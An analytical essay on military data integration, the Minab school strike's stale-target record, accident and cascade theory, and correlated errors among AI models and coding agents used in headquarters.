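These results are hard to add up. GAO found in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework to guide spending on CJADC2, the effort to connect the services and allies, or to track progress toward its goals. GAO had audited the effort for more than two years and interviewed officials from all 11 combatant commands. Officials at several commands could not explain how their projects contributed to it. The Pentagon had requested over $1.4 billion for CJADC2 for fiscal year 2025, but it did not list the 12 functions that the connected systems should perform until October 2024.

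GAO also found that experimenters had not shared their lessons widely. Members of the 18th Airborne Corps said that other organizations would struggle to repeat their results because nobody had formally documented the guidelines. The Scarlet Dragon result may therefore not carry over to an ordinary headquarters, since it came from one unusually capable corps.

GAO's audit criticized the Pentagon's management but did not find that the tools had failed. GAO called several of the efforts promising and mentioned other positive examples that remain classified. The Pentagon may therefore have better evidence than it has published.

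GAO recommended a framework for measuring progress, a way to share lessons, and a full assessment of the obstacles. The Pentagon agreed with the last two and partly with the first, arguing that its existing process for managing related programs could serve that purpose as it matured. GAO's web page for the audit lists all three recommendations as open. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (2025), which examined one part of the CJADC2 strategy, closed one recommendation after a Pentagon committee approved a framework for assessing information domains. The others stayed open, although officials had agreed to them.

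### From faster targeting to better results

The main question is whether the force fights better, and even a perfectly measured increase in speed would not show that. The number of targets struck measures only activity. A strike that hits a school, as one did in the Iranian city of Minab, can raise the total as much as a strike on a missile launcher. The total can also rise when a crew has to return because its first attack missed. Judging the benefit would require knowing how many targets the analysts had identified correctly, how many civilians died, and what the enemy could no longer do afterwards. None of the public figures for MSS measures these outcomes.

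Army Secretary Dan Driscoll makes the opposing case, arguing that the side that is quickest to detect a target, process the data and strike wins, as Quinn reports in *Army Eyes Broad NGC2 Rollout After Successful Prototype Campaign* (2026). This is almost literally true in some fights. Lawrence notes that in Ukraine even a small radio signal can lead drones to a unit within minutes. A headquarters that needs an hour to respond may be destroyed before it can.

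Delay can also make a strike less accurate. A truck moving at 30 miles an hour travels ten miles during a 20-minute approval process. A street that was empty when the analyst looked may be crowded by the time the bomb arrives. Critics of fast targeting sometimes overlook that a slow procedure is not necessarily a careful one.

Whether speed makes targeting more careful depends largely on how commanders use the time they save. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analyzing it, according to CSIS. Suppose an analyst has 100 minutes per target and software cuts the collecting from 97 minutes to seven. The analyst could then study one target for 93 minutes, or process ten targets and still study each for three. That tenfold increase, with no less analysis per target, is probably the best defense of the Pentagon's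 numbers. But the lawyer and the approving officer would then receive ten times as many files, and the software has not necessarily saved them any time.

The published results suggest that the military has mostly used the time saved by integration to reduce staff or strike more targets. Scarlet Dragon did the work with fewer people, and officials cited the number of targets struck as a success of the Iran campaign. That may be right when the targets are launchers that will move or fire within minutes. Driscoll's argument is much weaker for fixed targets. A building will usually still be there in an hour, and someone could spend that hour checking whether its use has changed since it was added to the database.

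## What did the Minab school strike reveal about linked and unlinked databases?

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the city of Minab while parents were collecting their children. An American analyst had apparently noticed years earlier that the building's use had changed, but recorded this in a tool that wasn't linked to the military's official target database. This is a strong argument for linking databases. But the targeting software also reportedly warned commanders that their data was old, and they went ahead, so linking the databases might not have prevented the strike.

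The Pentagon does not appear to have published its investigation. Most of what is public about the cause comes from anonymous officials.

### The strike and its victims

The physical facts are the most certain. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, in a building that had once belonged to the base. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers came down, and the school gained three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. A verified video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base on the day of the strike, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks.

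The number of missiles is less clear. *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), a legal analysis from Just Security, reports three in rapid succession. In *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), the Associated Press found damage to at least five buildings in the compound but could not establish how many munitions hit the school.

Counts of the dead differ too. Airwars, a London group that tracks recent conflicts, spent months verifying identities and named 157 people, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, according to the Associated Press. Airwars puts the total between 157 and 168. The Associated Press reports that Iranian state media counted 168 dead in total, but CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers. Iranian officials said at least 175 people died, according to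 The New York Times. The title of Mohammadi (2026), in *The Children of Minab*, refers to 167 students, while the publisher's introduction counts 168 dead, 110 of them students. The Airwars count is probably the most reliable because it rests on identified people.

The military's own investigation has preliminarily found that the United States was responsible for the strike, The New York Times reported on March 11. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that a general from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, and that Central Command still had it in July. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but by July he was saying that old intelligence or an American mistake might have led to the strike.

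### How the old record survived

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the military's intelligence service, maintains a database of thousands of possible targets. Each location has a "basic encyclopedia" number, and one organization is responsible for keeping its entry current. The organization responsible for Minab's entry was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff, according to a person familiar with the process cited in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*.

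According to people The New York Times interviewed about the preliminary findings, the entry still labeled the school as military when the DIA passed it to Central Command, where officers used it to create the coordinates. Accounts of the label vary. One Washington Post source said the military had identified the building as a factory, while later reporting described it as a naval facility.

An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019 using a digital intelligence tool that did not connect to the target database, according to a Bloomberg report that ran in the Los Angeles Times and was summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A US official gave the Associated Press a similar account, in which the analyst had identified the building as a school but the discovery did not spread far enough among intelligence and military staffs. The accounts agree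 that the analyst's finding was not adequately shared, although their anonymous sources may overlap. They differ on whether the analyst reported a school or only a changed site, which affects how much the note could have helped.

The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a target after the analyst raised concerns. When DIA data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against newer imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. By March, investigators had not established why nobody did. The DIA had also paid less attention to Iran's navy than to its missiles, so these records may have received less care.

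CNN reported another failure in July. According to Common Dreams' summary of the report, three sources said senior commanders had received warnings that the intelligence behind their target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two of the sources said the commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", to avoid delaying the target lists at the start of the war. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the alerts were inside the target-development platform. If so, the military had two different problems. The analyst's note never reached the people choosing targets, and those people bypassed the warnings about old data that did reach them.

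### MIDB, MARS and optional vetting

The target database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s. It relies heavily on manual data entry, so a change on the ground appears in the record only if someone notices it and types it in. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In the mid-2010s, some target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

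The DIA plans to replace MIDB with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which would automate much of this work. The transition is years behind schedule, and GAO had already reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, a DIA spokesperson did not address them directly but referred to the thorough work of its analysts.

MARS might have helped, but automation alone would not have corrected the Minab record. The new system would also have needed a feed from the analyst's tool and a way to choose between the two sources when they conflicted.

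Target vetting checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target and is supposed to catch such errors before a strike. Under US doctrine, it is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started the formal vetting process. The Washington Post's sources thought older targets might not have received updated vetting, given the speed and scale of the operation.

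Legal review is a poor substitute because the lawyer starts from the same DIA label. Just Security argues that review would not have exposed the underlying error. The laws of war do require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded that the United States clearly had not taken all feasible precautions at Minab. This seems right on the reported facts, since the school was a fixed building clearly visible to commercial satellites.

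The military made a similar mistake in 1999, when a language model could not have been the cause. The CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin".

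### The part AI played

Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported the same, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound had probably been on a list that people had compiled over decades.

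But MSS was part of the operation. The Washington Post reported that it suggested targets, issued their coordinates and ranked them by importance, with help from Anthropic's Claude. The officials' account could still be true, because a person could have created the bad record long before MSS could have processed it. No public evidence shows that MSS handled this record, or what it displayed if it did. The officials' denials also date from March, before reports of the missed note and the bypassed warnings, so they should not settle the question.

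Legal writers have therefore focused on how AI affects existing errors. Just Security suggests that MSS may have "laundered" the old label by giving it an appearance of analytical confidence. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI carried faulty intelligence into operations at unprecedented speed and left fewer opportunities to verify it. The general argument is plausible, because a staff that can process more targets has more old records to check. It's harder to apply to this strike, because commanders in a hurry to open a war can skip checks even without AI, and Lawfare instead blames the Pentagon's target selection process.

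Albergotti also writes that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since it can take in far more information than people. That depends on the information it receives. An AI system restricted to the official database would also have found the site listed as military. To avoid the error, it would have needed the analyst's note, a recent image or access to the internet.

### What might have stopped the strike

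If the analyst's tool had sent its notes to the target database, reviewers would have seen the note whenever they opened the record. Military experts told Albergotti that a target identified as a school would have been taken off the list. The link would therefore probably have saved the school if the note was as clear as the Associated Press's source suggests. Reviewers could more easily have overlooked a vague note about changes at the site.

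Commanders who bypassed one warning might also have bypassed this one, although that seems less likely. A note that a particular building is a school is much harder to dismiss than a general warning about old data, which can apply to hundreds of targets. The bigger limitation is that a link can only pass on what someone has recorded, and other buildings on the list may have changed use without any analyst writing it down.

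A rule keeping stale records off the strike list would not have depended on the analyst. If CNN's sources are right, the platform could already detect that the data was old, so the Pentagon could have set it to lock those targets until someone verified them again.

Such a rule should measure a record's age from the date of its evidence. If age were measured from the last review, the Minab record could have counted as fresh, because staff kept reviewing it. Even recent evidence would not help if nobody examined it properly. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The fence and the new entrances were already there by then, so the image may have shown the mistake all along.

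The rule would also have had a military disadvantage. Analysts had been unable to update all the information before the first day's strikes, and nobody has published how many targets relied on old data. A strict rule might have kept many real bases out of the opening attack, when surprise was most valuable, so commanders would understandably want the power to waive it. But if the same commander could waive it for a whole list at once, the rule would be little better than the warnings. The rule could instead require an officer outside the operation to approve each exception. That would be slower, but it would ensure that somebody looked at each building.

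The military could also have checked the location without using the shared data. A reviewer would have received only the coordinates and used current images and public sources to work out what was there. This check probably had the best chance of saving the school, because it didn't depend on the note or an accurate record of the data's age. The school had had an online presence for years, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing target data with services such as Google Maps and flagging conflicts for a person to examine.

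A first screening of 1,000 targets against public maps, roughly the first day's total, would take about 167 hours at ten minutes per target, or one working day for 21 people. By comparison, the Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying targets and building their lists. Public maps contain errors, though, and an enemy who knew about the check could label a barracks as a school. A mismatch between a map and the target list should therefore lead to a closer look rather than automatic removal.

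The Pentagon's no-strike list was already close to an independent check. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the list was well known to be out of date. The center had been working on updates, but stopped after Hegseth cut its staff. A separate list also goes out of date unless it has its own people to maintain it.

Linked databases and a separate check are therefore compatible. The analyst's finding should have reached everyone who used the record, which calls for linked data. But the authority to clear an old record should belong to someone who isn't under pressure to fill the strike list, and that person needs evidence from outside the record. Without that check, better links could spread an unverified label to more people.

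The same distinction applies to the investigation. Cohen's sources said Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to interviews about the strike, even though the lessons could have helped commanders who were still attacking Iran. A US official replied that the case required an investigator independent of the command and the agencies involved. That is a good reason to separate the investigator from the people under investigation, but not to keep safety lessons from officers who are still choosing targets.

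## How does a failure spread from one connected system to others?

The old label on the Minab school spread from a database to a strike without anything breaking down. Engineers and sociologists have studied for decades how failures spread, mostly in power plants, aircraft and electrical grids. Their work helps militaries decide how tightly to connect their systems, but most of it deals with accidents, and militaries also face enemies who cause failures on purpose.

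### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents even if everyone involved works carefully. Perrow calls these accidents normal, though they can be very rare, because they come from the way the system is built. In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, he traces them to a combination of complex interactions and tight coupling.

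In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot directly observe. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in one stage can cause trouble in another that seems unrelated. An assembly line is much simpler, since a jam in the middle won't affect the far end in unexpected ways.

Tight coupling means that steps follow each other quickly in a fixed order, with little slack and few substitutes. A dam is tightly coupled but easy to understand. When part of it fails, people can understand what is happening but can't stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can usually replace an absent teacher, and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision.

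Three Mile Island had both properties. Four things went wrong, one of them in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any of them alone. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators responded as they had been trained to, and this made the accident worse. Over half of the core melted, and all of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not understood the problem.

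Perrow's chart of risky systems puts military early warning near nuclear plants. The chart doesn't include targeting platforms, but his criteria, coupling and complexity, are easy to apply to them. The old "swivel chair" arrangement, in which staff moved between separate screens, was slow and loosely coupled because work paused at every screen. Joining the systems into one platform removes those pauses, which makes the coupling tighter. It also adds complexity, because one record feeds the bomb calculation, the harm estimate and the fuel plan. Speed alone doesn't make a platform tightly coupled, though. It still has some slack if an officer can stop the sequence and get the same information another way.

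Perrow applied his theory of normal accidents narrowly. He attributed the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters to large, avoidable mistakes by designers, managers and workers. Bourrier (2011) reviewed this research and also concluded that the theory fits very few accidents. Minab probably wasn't a normal accident either, based on the reported facts. Failing to update a record and bypassing a warning are ordinary mistakes, and people could have avoided them without redesigning the whole system.

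### The reply from high-reliability research

Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organizations that do dangerous work but seldom have accidents. Their best-known cases are aircraft carriers and US air traffic control. They credited the safety record of these "high-reliability organizations" to technical expertise, constant attention to problems, backup people and equipment, and a willingness to let front-line workers decide in a crisis. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing plane, and the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

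In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues criticized both camps. They pointed out that Perrow rated entire industries, even though engineers can design a plant or an aircraft to be more or less tightly coupled. His chart also predicts accident rates poorly. Commercial aircraft rarely crash but are in its most dangerous corner, while mining, which has historically killed many people, is in a safer position.

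Their criticism of the optimists is more useful for military command. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers kept it loosely coupled. The designers divided the airspace into sectors, limited the handoffs between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. This is a good precedent for compartmentalization, but the sectors aren't isolated, since controllers still pass every flight from one to the next.

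The carrier studies took place in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather without major consequences. In war, a captain has to launch aircraft when the campaign needs them. Leveson and colleagues also observed that a sailor can abort a landing but cannot order one. Aborting is nearly always safe because the sky around a carrier is fairly empty. At a busy airport, a pilot who aborts a landing can come dangerously close to a plane taking off.

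A strike platform could copy the carrier rule and let anyone who notices a problem pause a strike, even though only a few people can order one. The rule would have to treat fixed buildings differently from launchers that may fire within minutes, because pausing a strike on a launcher could lead to deaths.

Leveson and colleagues also distinguish reliability from safety. In 1999, NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed even though its legs and software both worked as specified. The legs sent a brief, expected signal when they unfolded during descent, and the software treated it as a landing and shut down the engines.

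Two military programs could each work as designed but fail when connected. Suppose one program marks a target record as "current" whenever someone reviews it, and another treats "current" as proof of recent imagery. Each would pass its own tests. The error would probably appear only in a test that ran both programs on a recently reviewed record with old imagery.

### Three checks with a shared cause

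People usually guard against a failed part with a spare, and against a careless reviewer with a second reviewer. These backups work only if they don't fail for the same reason as the original. The space shuttle Challenger had a backup for the O-ring that sealed a joint in its booster rocket, but when the first ring failed, it caused the second to fail too. The backup also made managers more confident that a cold-weather launch would be safe.

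Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The nuclear industry has led the study of such failures since the 1970s, according to *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a university teaching text by Rausand and Lundteigen. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, reports that when inspectors find a deficiency in one component, the chance that its duplicates share it is often a substantial part of the risk.

In a hypothetical target review, three checks each miss 10% of bad targets. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given bad target is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

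Now suppose that a fifth of each check's misses come from a shared cause, such as an outdated record that all three reviewers consult. Engineers write this fraction as β, and the chance that one check misses as p. The chance that a bad target passes all three checks is then roughly:

P ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)³

The first term, 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, is the chance that the shared cause defeats all three checks at once. The second, 0.08³ or about 0.05%, is the chance that three separate misses coincide. The total is about 2.05%, about 20 times the figure for independent checks.

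If a campaign had 13,000 target nominations, equal to the number of targets struck in Iran, and 1% were bad, reviewers would face 130 bad nominations. The table shows how many would pass review under different arrangements.

| Arrangement (invented rates) | Chance that a bad target passes | Expected passes out of 130 |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 0.1% | 0.13 |
| Three checks, a fifth of misses shared | 2.05% | 2.7 |
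| Four checks, a fifth of misses shared | 2.00% | 2.6 |
| Three checks, a tenth of misses shared | 1.07% | 1.4 |
| Two checks that share a fifth of misses, plus one independent check | 0.26% | 0.34 |

Adding a fourth reviewer who reads the same record barely reduces the number of bad targets that pass, but giving one of the original three a separate source of evidence cuts that number by almost 90%. A headquarters that wants safer targeting should therefore probably use its next hour of staff time to check the site independently before adding another reviewer.

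The formula is crude because it assumes that the shared cause disables every component in the group, as PTC's software manual page *Beta Factor Model* explains. But one alert reviewer might still notice an outdated record. Engineers have finer methods for such cases. For example, the alpha-factor model, described in an NRC handbook, can represent a cause that disables two components out of three.

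The bigger difficulty is estimating β. Nuclear plants have long records of failed pumps and valves, but no military appears to have published comparable records for target reviews. The value of β will also vary with the type of error. If every reviewer trusts the same outdated label, β could be close to 1, and three checks would be little better than one. Using AI models that share training data or a supplier could also raise β.

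### Cascades between networks

In a cascade, unlike a common-cause failure, each failure causes the next. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models this with two networks that depend on each other. In its example, each power station relies on one computer for control, and each computer relies on one station for electricity.

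The cascade begins when some stations fail at random and the computers that depend on them lose power. Losing those stations may break the power network into pieces. In the model, only the largest connected piece keeps working, so every station outside it stops, along with its computer. These losses break up the computer network. Because its wiring is different, it breaks in different places and cuts off computers whose stations were still working. Those stations then stop, and the damage goes back and forth until the remaining stations and computers are connected within both networks or none remain. In an example from a companion paper, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), losing one power station blacks out more than half of the system.

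A single randomly wired network needs an average of just over one link per node to hold together, but Buldyrev and colleagues calculated that two interdependent networks need about 2.5. If nodes have four links on average, a single network can lose nearly 75% of its nodes at random before its large connected piece disappears, while an interdependent pair collapses after losing about 39%.

An interdependent pair of networks can also collapse suddenly, whereas an isolated network shrinks gradually as it loses nodes, according to the review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020). In the four-link example, about 31% of the nodes would still be working just before the critical point and almost none just after it.

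*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) reached a more favorable conclusion about connecting networks. The paper models load, which can stand for electricity or, in a headquarters, a backlog of work. Each node can hold a limited amount, and when it receives more, it passes its load to its neighbors, which may overflow too.

One study simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes each and varied the number of links between them. Raising the share of nodes linked to the other network from almost zero to about 7.5% made a large cascade in either network about 70% less likely, because the neighboring network absorbed excess load. Beyond that point the risk rose again, because additional links let overloads spread between the networks by more paths. They also raised the total load that the combined system could carry, which led to larger cascades.

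Even the best level of connection had disadvantages. Small cascades became more common with every added link, and the largest cascades across both networks grew. The best level also differed between networks with different capacities. In one simulation, the weaker network did best with links at about 5% of its nodes, and the stronger one at about 30%.

Two intelligence cells that send each other their overflow would face a similar choice about how much to share. Sharing some of it would help each cell get through a busy night. If they shared everything, a surge at the larger cell could swamp the smaller one, so the smaller cell would have good reason to want a stricter limit than the larger one would.

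The models' results differ partly because their links do different things. Buldyrev's links only transmit failure, while Brummitt's can also relieve overloaded networks. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, modeled another benefit of links. They simulated Poland's power grid joined to a communications network that could detect overloaded lines and adjust supply and demand before the lines failed.

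After a random loss of 5% of the nodes, more coupling between the power grid and its communications network made the grid sturdier. This held whether the communications equipment had reliable batteries or sometimes failed along with the local power. More coupling made the grid less sturdy only when losing a communications node instantly shut down the power equipment beside it. Korkali and colleagues considered that design unrealistic because engineers normally take care to prevent it.

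For a military, probably the most useful cascade result is that the effect of connecting two systems depends on whether each can work without the other. Connecting a supply office to the strike planners' map should make both more resilient if each can continue for a while alone. But if the planners' software can't open a target file when the supply feed is down, the connection makes the planners more vulnerable to failure.

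### What the models leave out

None of these models represents a headquarters, so planners should not use their numbers as design targets, for example by giving 7.5% of military offices outside links. The simulated networks are wired mostly at random, while the links in military networks depend on rank, budgets and secrecy rules.

The models also leave out most of what people do when equipment fails. A staff that loses its shared map can use an hour-old copy, call another unit by radio, or act on the commander's intent. This suggests that Buldyrev's model exaggerates the danger for a well-trained force, though it may be reasonably accurate for one that has forgotten how to work without the platform.

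In another respect, the models understate the risk, because their nodes either work or fail and a failed node is easy to recognize. A database that sends out a wrong coordinate appears to work normally, and better connections spread the error to more users. Battery backups would not have protected the school in Minab, because the error could spread without any part of the network going down.

### Random faults and attacks on hubs

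The three simulations also begin with chance events, such as a random failure or a small added load, whereas an enemy chooses where to start. This difference matters most in a network with hubs, which are a few nodes that have far more connections than the rest.

In a network of 1,000 nodes, ten of which are hubs, ten random node failures would leave every hub intact about 90% of the time. An attacker who knows the network can destroy all ten hubs with ten strikes. Years of reliable service in peacetime are therefore weak evidence of how the network would perform under attack.

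Hubs can also fail through their connections to other networks. A single network with hubs survives random failures better than one without them, if both have the same average number of links per node. But Buldyrev and colleagues found that when two networks depend on each other, hubs make the pair more vulnerable to such failures. A hub in one network may rely on a poorly connected node in the other and fail when that node fails. For example, a heavily guarded data center could depend on an ordinary electrical substation, and an attacker could then shut down the data center by disabling the substation, without breaking into the data center itself.

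The common-cause formula has a related weakness in war, because its β is an average over past accidents. An enemy who discovers a flaw that several systems share can trigger it deliberately, at the worst moment. Even a shared flaw that has rarely caused accidents may therefore deserve more attention than its record suggests.

### Chinese writing on systems confrontation

This kind of attack is central to how China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), thinks about war. In *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare*, a 2018 study for the research institute RAND, Jeffrey Engstrom found the idea in hundreds of PLA articles and dozens of military textbooks going back more than two decades. Chinese theorists developed it after watching the United States defeat Iraq in 1991. They came to see war as a contest between whole systems of sensors, weapons, networks and headquarters,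 in which one side can win by disabling the other's system.

*Emulating China's Systems Confrontation Warfare Concept for U.S. Army Training* (Freese, 2025) describes how China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) would target an opponent's systems for command, firepower, information, intelligence and support. The PLA would attack command first, to paralyze decisions, and then advanced weapons, support and finally morale. Its methods include jamming, cyberattacks and missiles, though missiles may play only a supporting part. Once the opponent's units can no longer coordinate, the PLA would surround and destroy them separately.

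Freese writes that Chinese forces prefer "weak but vital nodes" where they have an advantage. Such a node need not be the most connected one, which is probably also the best defended. The substation behind the data center would fit this description well, and a satellite ground station might too. Freese lists ground stations as likely targets, along with corps command posts, theater networks and the US command that moves troops and supplies.

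The idea was still current in 2026, when slides from the National Defense University, a US military school, summarized it as a theory that an enemy "loses the will and ability to resist" once its operational system cannot function. According to the slides, the PLA is developing a related concept that would use big data and AI to assess an opponent's systems and choose targets. In The Washington Times, Gertz (2026) quotes a text on air warfare that describes causing the "cognitive collapse" of an enemy's system of systems.

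These sources are much better evidence of what the PLA wants to do than of whether it could. Freese was also writing for Americans who play the enemy in exercises, where a capable opponent makes for better training. According to the slides, the theory also requires China's own system to keep functioning. A PLA that relies on a highly connected force would give its opponents similar targets.

Under this doctrine, the PLA wants to cut an opponent's connections because they are valuable. Its goal is an opponent whose units cannot see a common picture or support one another, and a force that never connected its units would already be partly in that state. American critics of integration can cite the doctrine as a reason to avoid creating a single platform worth attacking, but it better supports building connections that a unit can lose and still keep fighting.

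That would not protect against deception. Freese expects an opponent using these methods to feed a commander false and misleading information while restricting access to accurate reports. A false report would reach more headquarters through a shared map than through a separate system, though the shared map would also give each headquarters more sources that might contradict it.

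## What new shared failures do AI models and agents bring?

AI models and agents add four ways for one error to spread through a headquarters. Many offices may use the same model and share its blind spot. Corrupted data can mislead every tool that reads it. Software may save a model's guess in a database, where a later reader takes it for independent evidence. Agents can build on each other's mistakes as they pass work along. Human staffs fail in all these ways too, but AI can do so faster and in more offices at once, and its errors usually read as fluently as its correct answers.

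### One model in many offices

Suppose five headquarters use the same language model to translate intercepted messages, and the model mistranslates a local word for "grain store" as "ammunition store". All five will get the same error, so their reports will agree if they compare them. Five human translators could also get the word wrong, but probably at least one of them would know it.

Giving the headquarters different models may only partly remedy this, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared language models on two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. Every model on a leaderboard had answered the same multiple-choice questions. When two models on the smaller leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average.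 Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company tended to overlap more. Accurate models also overlapped more with each other, even when they came from different companies. A military that buys the best model from each of two suppliers may therefore get less variety than it expected.

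These figures cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often that happens. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured this for pairs drawn from 15 models. If the two models accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept it is:

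P = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4%. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family, which would raise this shared rate to 9.8%. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation to 0.26, which would lower the shared rate only to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate to 10%, with the correlation still at 0.36, would lower the shared rate to 4.2%.

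These numbers suggest that a headquarters would gain more from better models than from more varied ones. The actual measurements showed even less benefit from variety. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families and 9.8% when they came from the same family. With another method, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

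Larger panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences related to each other, such as whether one followed from the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors (φ) was 0.391. Under a standard formula for the equivalent number of independent votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of voters, the nine votes were worth about 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

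On the same measure, human annotators were worth 5.8 votes. The comparison slightly favors the humans, because the "right" answer was whatever most people said, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Some of the models' shared errors may therefore be defensible readings. A commander should still treat nine agreeing models as closer to two opinions than nine.

Comparing models two at a time can also understate how often all of them fail. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including several of the strongest then available, on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), while the correlations between pairs had implied about 2%. Seventeen problems is a small sample, but choosing among the 67 models could not have produced a right answer to any of those problems.

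### The missile-interceptor experiments

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Some had proposed having separate teams write the same program and using the majority result, assuming the teams would make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Six programs never failed in a million tests, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

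The same failures appeared at different universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. The students often made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem. Several, for instance, overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line.

Supporters of the voting method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some had misstated what it did. The original paper covered only one small program and concluded that voting might still work, but less reliably than the theory predicted.

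Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Working from the same specification, the agents produced 48 programs good enough to test. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, against an expected 115. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many programs, including ones in different languages and from different companies' agents, drew the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them.

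Voting still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group. But one bad program caused more than half of the individual failures. Without it, the average program would have failed about 173 times, so much of the gain came from outvoting one obvious outlier.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result when it compared programs that twelve models wrote for 224 programming problems. Taking the majority answer of five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. Groups of programs from a single model achieved less than a third of that possible gain.

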